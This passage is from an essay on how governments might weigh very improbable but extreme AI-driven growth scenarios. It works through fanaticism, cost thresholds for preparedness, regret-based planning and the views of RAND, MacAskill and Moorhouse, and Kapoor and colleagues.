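| "Better than" does not carry over from one comparison to the next | Each trade can be an improvement without the last ticket being better than the first |

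A limit on value is fairly plausible for wealth but much less so for suffering, since another year of misery doesn't seem any less bad just because many others came before it. Limits also have the odd consequence that events nobody can affect may change what people ought to do now, because how close the world already is to the limit may depend on what happened in remote places and times.

Ignoring small probabilities is less sensible than it sounds, because almost any outcome becomes improbable enough to ignore if one describes it in enough detail. Growth of exactly 1,043.7 percent has a tiny probability, and so does every other exact figure.

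Those who accept fanaticism must also accept Pascal's original argument that any chance of an infinite reward, however small, would outweigh every finite good. Beckstead and Thomas argue that even someone who is unsure about fanaticism will end up acting as a fanatic if they give it any credence and weigh rival theories by expected value.

Francis's *Summary* of their paper gives everyday examples of the two extremes. It would be timid to run out of toilet paper for fear of traffic on the way to the shop, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party to celebrate tomorrow's lottery win. Most decisions about growth are much closer to these than to the devil's offers. The illustrative chances of 1,000 percent growth before 2100 ranged from about 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 6. Weitzman roughly puts the chance of a very large asteroid hitting the earth within two centuries at around one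 in a million, and governments still pay astronomers to look for one. It isn't fair to call people fanatical for preparing for 1,000 percent growth if they think it has a 1 percent chance, though it would be fair if they argued that the stakes justified the same effort at one chance in a trillion.

### When a preparation pays for itself

Suppose a government could prepare an emergency programme to support people who lose their livelihoods in very rapid automation. Setting it up would cost 0.1 percent of one year's income. Without it, a year of 1,000 percent growth would halve that year's income for a fifth of the population. The programme would prevent half of this harm.

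With logarithmic utility, the harm is 0.2 × ln 2 = 0.139, and the programme prevents 0.069 of it. The cost is 0.001, so the programme pays for itself if the probability of such a year is at least

0.001 / 0.069 = 1.4%

If the people affected would lose nine tenths of their income instead of half, the threshold drops to 0.4 percent. The calculation leaves out the gain in total output because the programme doesn't change it. The case for a preparation depends on how much good it would do if the scenario happened, which can be very different from how good or bad the scenario is.

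The threshold also depends on how long the government would have to keep paying. If the programme cost 0.1 percent of income every year until 2100, the total over 74 years would be 0.074. That is more than the harm it prevents, so the programme would not be worth having for this purpose even if a year of 1,000 percent growth were certain. The government could instead keep a plan on paper, which might cost a hundredth as much to maintain, and pay the full expense only once there were signs that the programme was needed. The threshold would then return to 1.1 percent, or 2.5 percent if the government also paid for one false alarm.

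Milder scenarios can justify the same programme. If it would do a fifth as much good in a boom of 15 percent growth with mass unemployment, a 7 percent chance of such a boom would be enough to cover the one-time cost, even if the government gave 1,000 percent growth zero probability.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Governments and companies often can't agree on probabilities, so many use scenario planning. They describe a few very different futures and ask how each plan would turn out in each one. Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030 could be used this way, but a planner would have to add one for growth above 15 percent.

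Robust decision-making looks for a plan that does tolerably well across many futures, even if it is the best in none. One way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much worse a plan does than the best choice for the future that occurs. The table continues the example with losses multiplied by 100 and adds an expensive programme that costs 5 and prevents all the harm.

| Plan | Loss at 3% growth | Loss at 15% | Loss at 1,000% | Largest regret |
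|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 2.8 | 13.9 | 8.9 |
| Cheap programme | 0.1 | 1.5 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Expensive programme | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The cheap programme is the robust choice because its regret never exceeds 2. But the method only partly avoids the problem of tiny probabilities, since planners still have to decide which futures to include. If they add a fourth future in which the loss without preparation is 100, and the cheap programme again prevents half of it, the expensive programme has the smallest maximum regret, however improbable that future is.

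The American research institute RAND recommends a similar approach to superintelligence, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*. Because so much about the next phase of AI is unknown, RAND wants the United States to spend money now to keep its options open. Its proposals include tools to track what domestic and foreign AI systems can do, technology to verify international agreements, and "break-glass plans" for a crisis. Most of these would be useful at almost any rate of growth.

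Keeping options open works only if a warning comes early enough. GDP figures would warn too late, since even an explosively growing industry barely affects them until shortly before it dominates the economy. The doubling times of robots, machine tools and power plants would probably provide an earlier warning.

Paul Christiano proposed defining a "slow" takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and over some eight-year period before it first doubles within two. An eight-year doubling means growth of about 9 percent a year, so a government could treat that rate as an alarm and decide now which plans to activate if growth reached it. If growth skipped these stages, the only warnings left would be physical measures and tests of AI systems.

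### Preparing for a century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much of the preparation can't wait for a warning. They think AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade soon after it matches human researchers. They estimate that this would take about 10,000 times as much thinking as researchers do now, allowing for slow experiments, and that AI could supply at least a million times more than that. The 10,000 figure assumes that extra thinking can make up for slow experiments fairly easily. If it can't, AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results, however many of them there were.

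Their main concern is that technology would speed up while people did not. If the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, the Manhattan Project would have started only three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

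Official procedures have the same problem. During the COVID pandemic, the American drug regulator held a key meeting on a vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. In an economy growing by 1,000 percent a year, output would rise by 22 percent in a month, and more than 14,000-fold during a president's four-year term if energy supplies allowed growth to last that long.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that aligned superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people and reliably does what they want, would be better than anyone today at solving some of these problems, such as the search for new drugs. But other problems may need attention sooner. Someone might use less advanced AI to seize power before superintelligence existed, and whoever controlled superintelligence later might not want the problem solved. Treaties and new institutions also take years to negotiate,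 and earlier elections and appointments will have decided who is in office when the acceleration begins. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, building AI tools that help officials make decisions, and starting early on rules for the ownership of resources in space.

This argument is a good reason to take rapid change seriously, but it adds little reason to give weight to the most extreme growth rates, such as 1,000 percent a year. By their own account, faster technology alone would produce most of the dangers, even without an industrial explosion.

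### Institutions and resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but at a pace that people and organisations set. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they reject two common attitudes. One is the belief that superintelligence will remove every obstacle, which they find among both the heads of AI companies and some of those companies' fiercest critics. The other treats present institutions as fixed and tries to make technology fit them. Their position builds on *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but were still "normal" in their sense.

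In medicine, for example, AI might find new drugs very quickly, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues start from that observation and ask whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing and how regulators would have to change. Since they expect capable AI to be widely available, they don't want to rely only on making AI systems safe or restricting who has them. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

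If they are right about the pace, growth of 1,000 percent is practically impossible while human institutions stay in charge. Yet many of their recommendations resemble those of MacAskill and Moorhouse, who also want to reform slow institutions and think it is a mistake to work only on AI alignment. A government unsure which side is right about speed could start with the measures both support. For example, a hospital system that copes better with an epidemic is useful at any rate of growth.

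The two views lead to different choices about preparations that make sense only if change is very fast. Rules for mining other planets, for example, are urgent if industry may outgrow the earth within a few years, but can wait if that is a century away. Removing obstacles to growth can also conflict with caution. Faster permits and drug trials would spread the benefits of AI sooner but weaken some of the constraints that now make 1,000 percent growth improbable.

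The disagreement about speed can partly be tested. Kapoor and colleagues plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research on its own, as an early warning that it might soon improve itself. In the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers written by AI agents. Such tests are cheap, and a change in the results should lead both sides to revise their views.

### What extreme scenarios crowd out

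Officials, researchers and journalists have limited time, and an economy that grows elevenfold in a year is far more gripping than a 10 percent fall in office workers' pay. Attention to the extreme case can also serve particular interests. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) accuses technology leaders of promoting the idea that godlike AI is inevitable and that only they can keep humanity safe from it. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) responds to a broader scepticism, arguing that many very well-informed people expect superintelligence and unprecedented growth soon, so it would be wrong to dismiss them all as charlatans. These points can both be true without determining how much time the extreme scenario deserves.

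Taking the earlier example as a rough guide, if a boom of 15 percent growth does a fifth as much preventable harm as a year at 1,000 percent but is twenty times as likely, it deserves four times as much effort. The extreme case deserves more weight than this only if it brings dangers that the milder one doesn't, such as a permanent seizure of power. But those dangers could also arise at 15 percent growth, so it is usually better to study them directly than to study 1,000 percent growth.

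The main argument for studying extreme growth scenarios is that they are neglected. Thousands of people already work on AI and jobs, so one more would probably discover little new. But nobody has yet made an engineering estimate of how fast improved factories could reproduce themselves, so a small team could learn a great deal about whether 1,000 percent growth is possible, at a negligible cost to any government.
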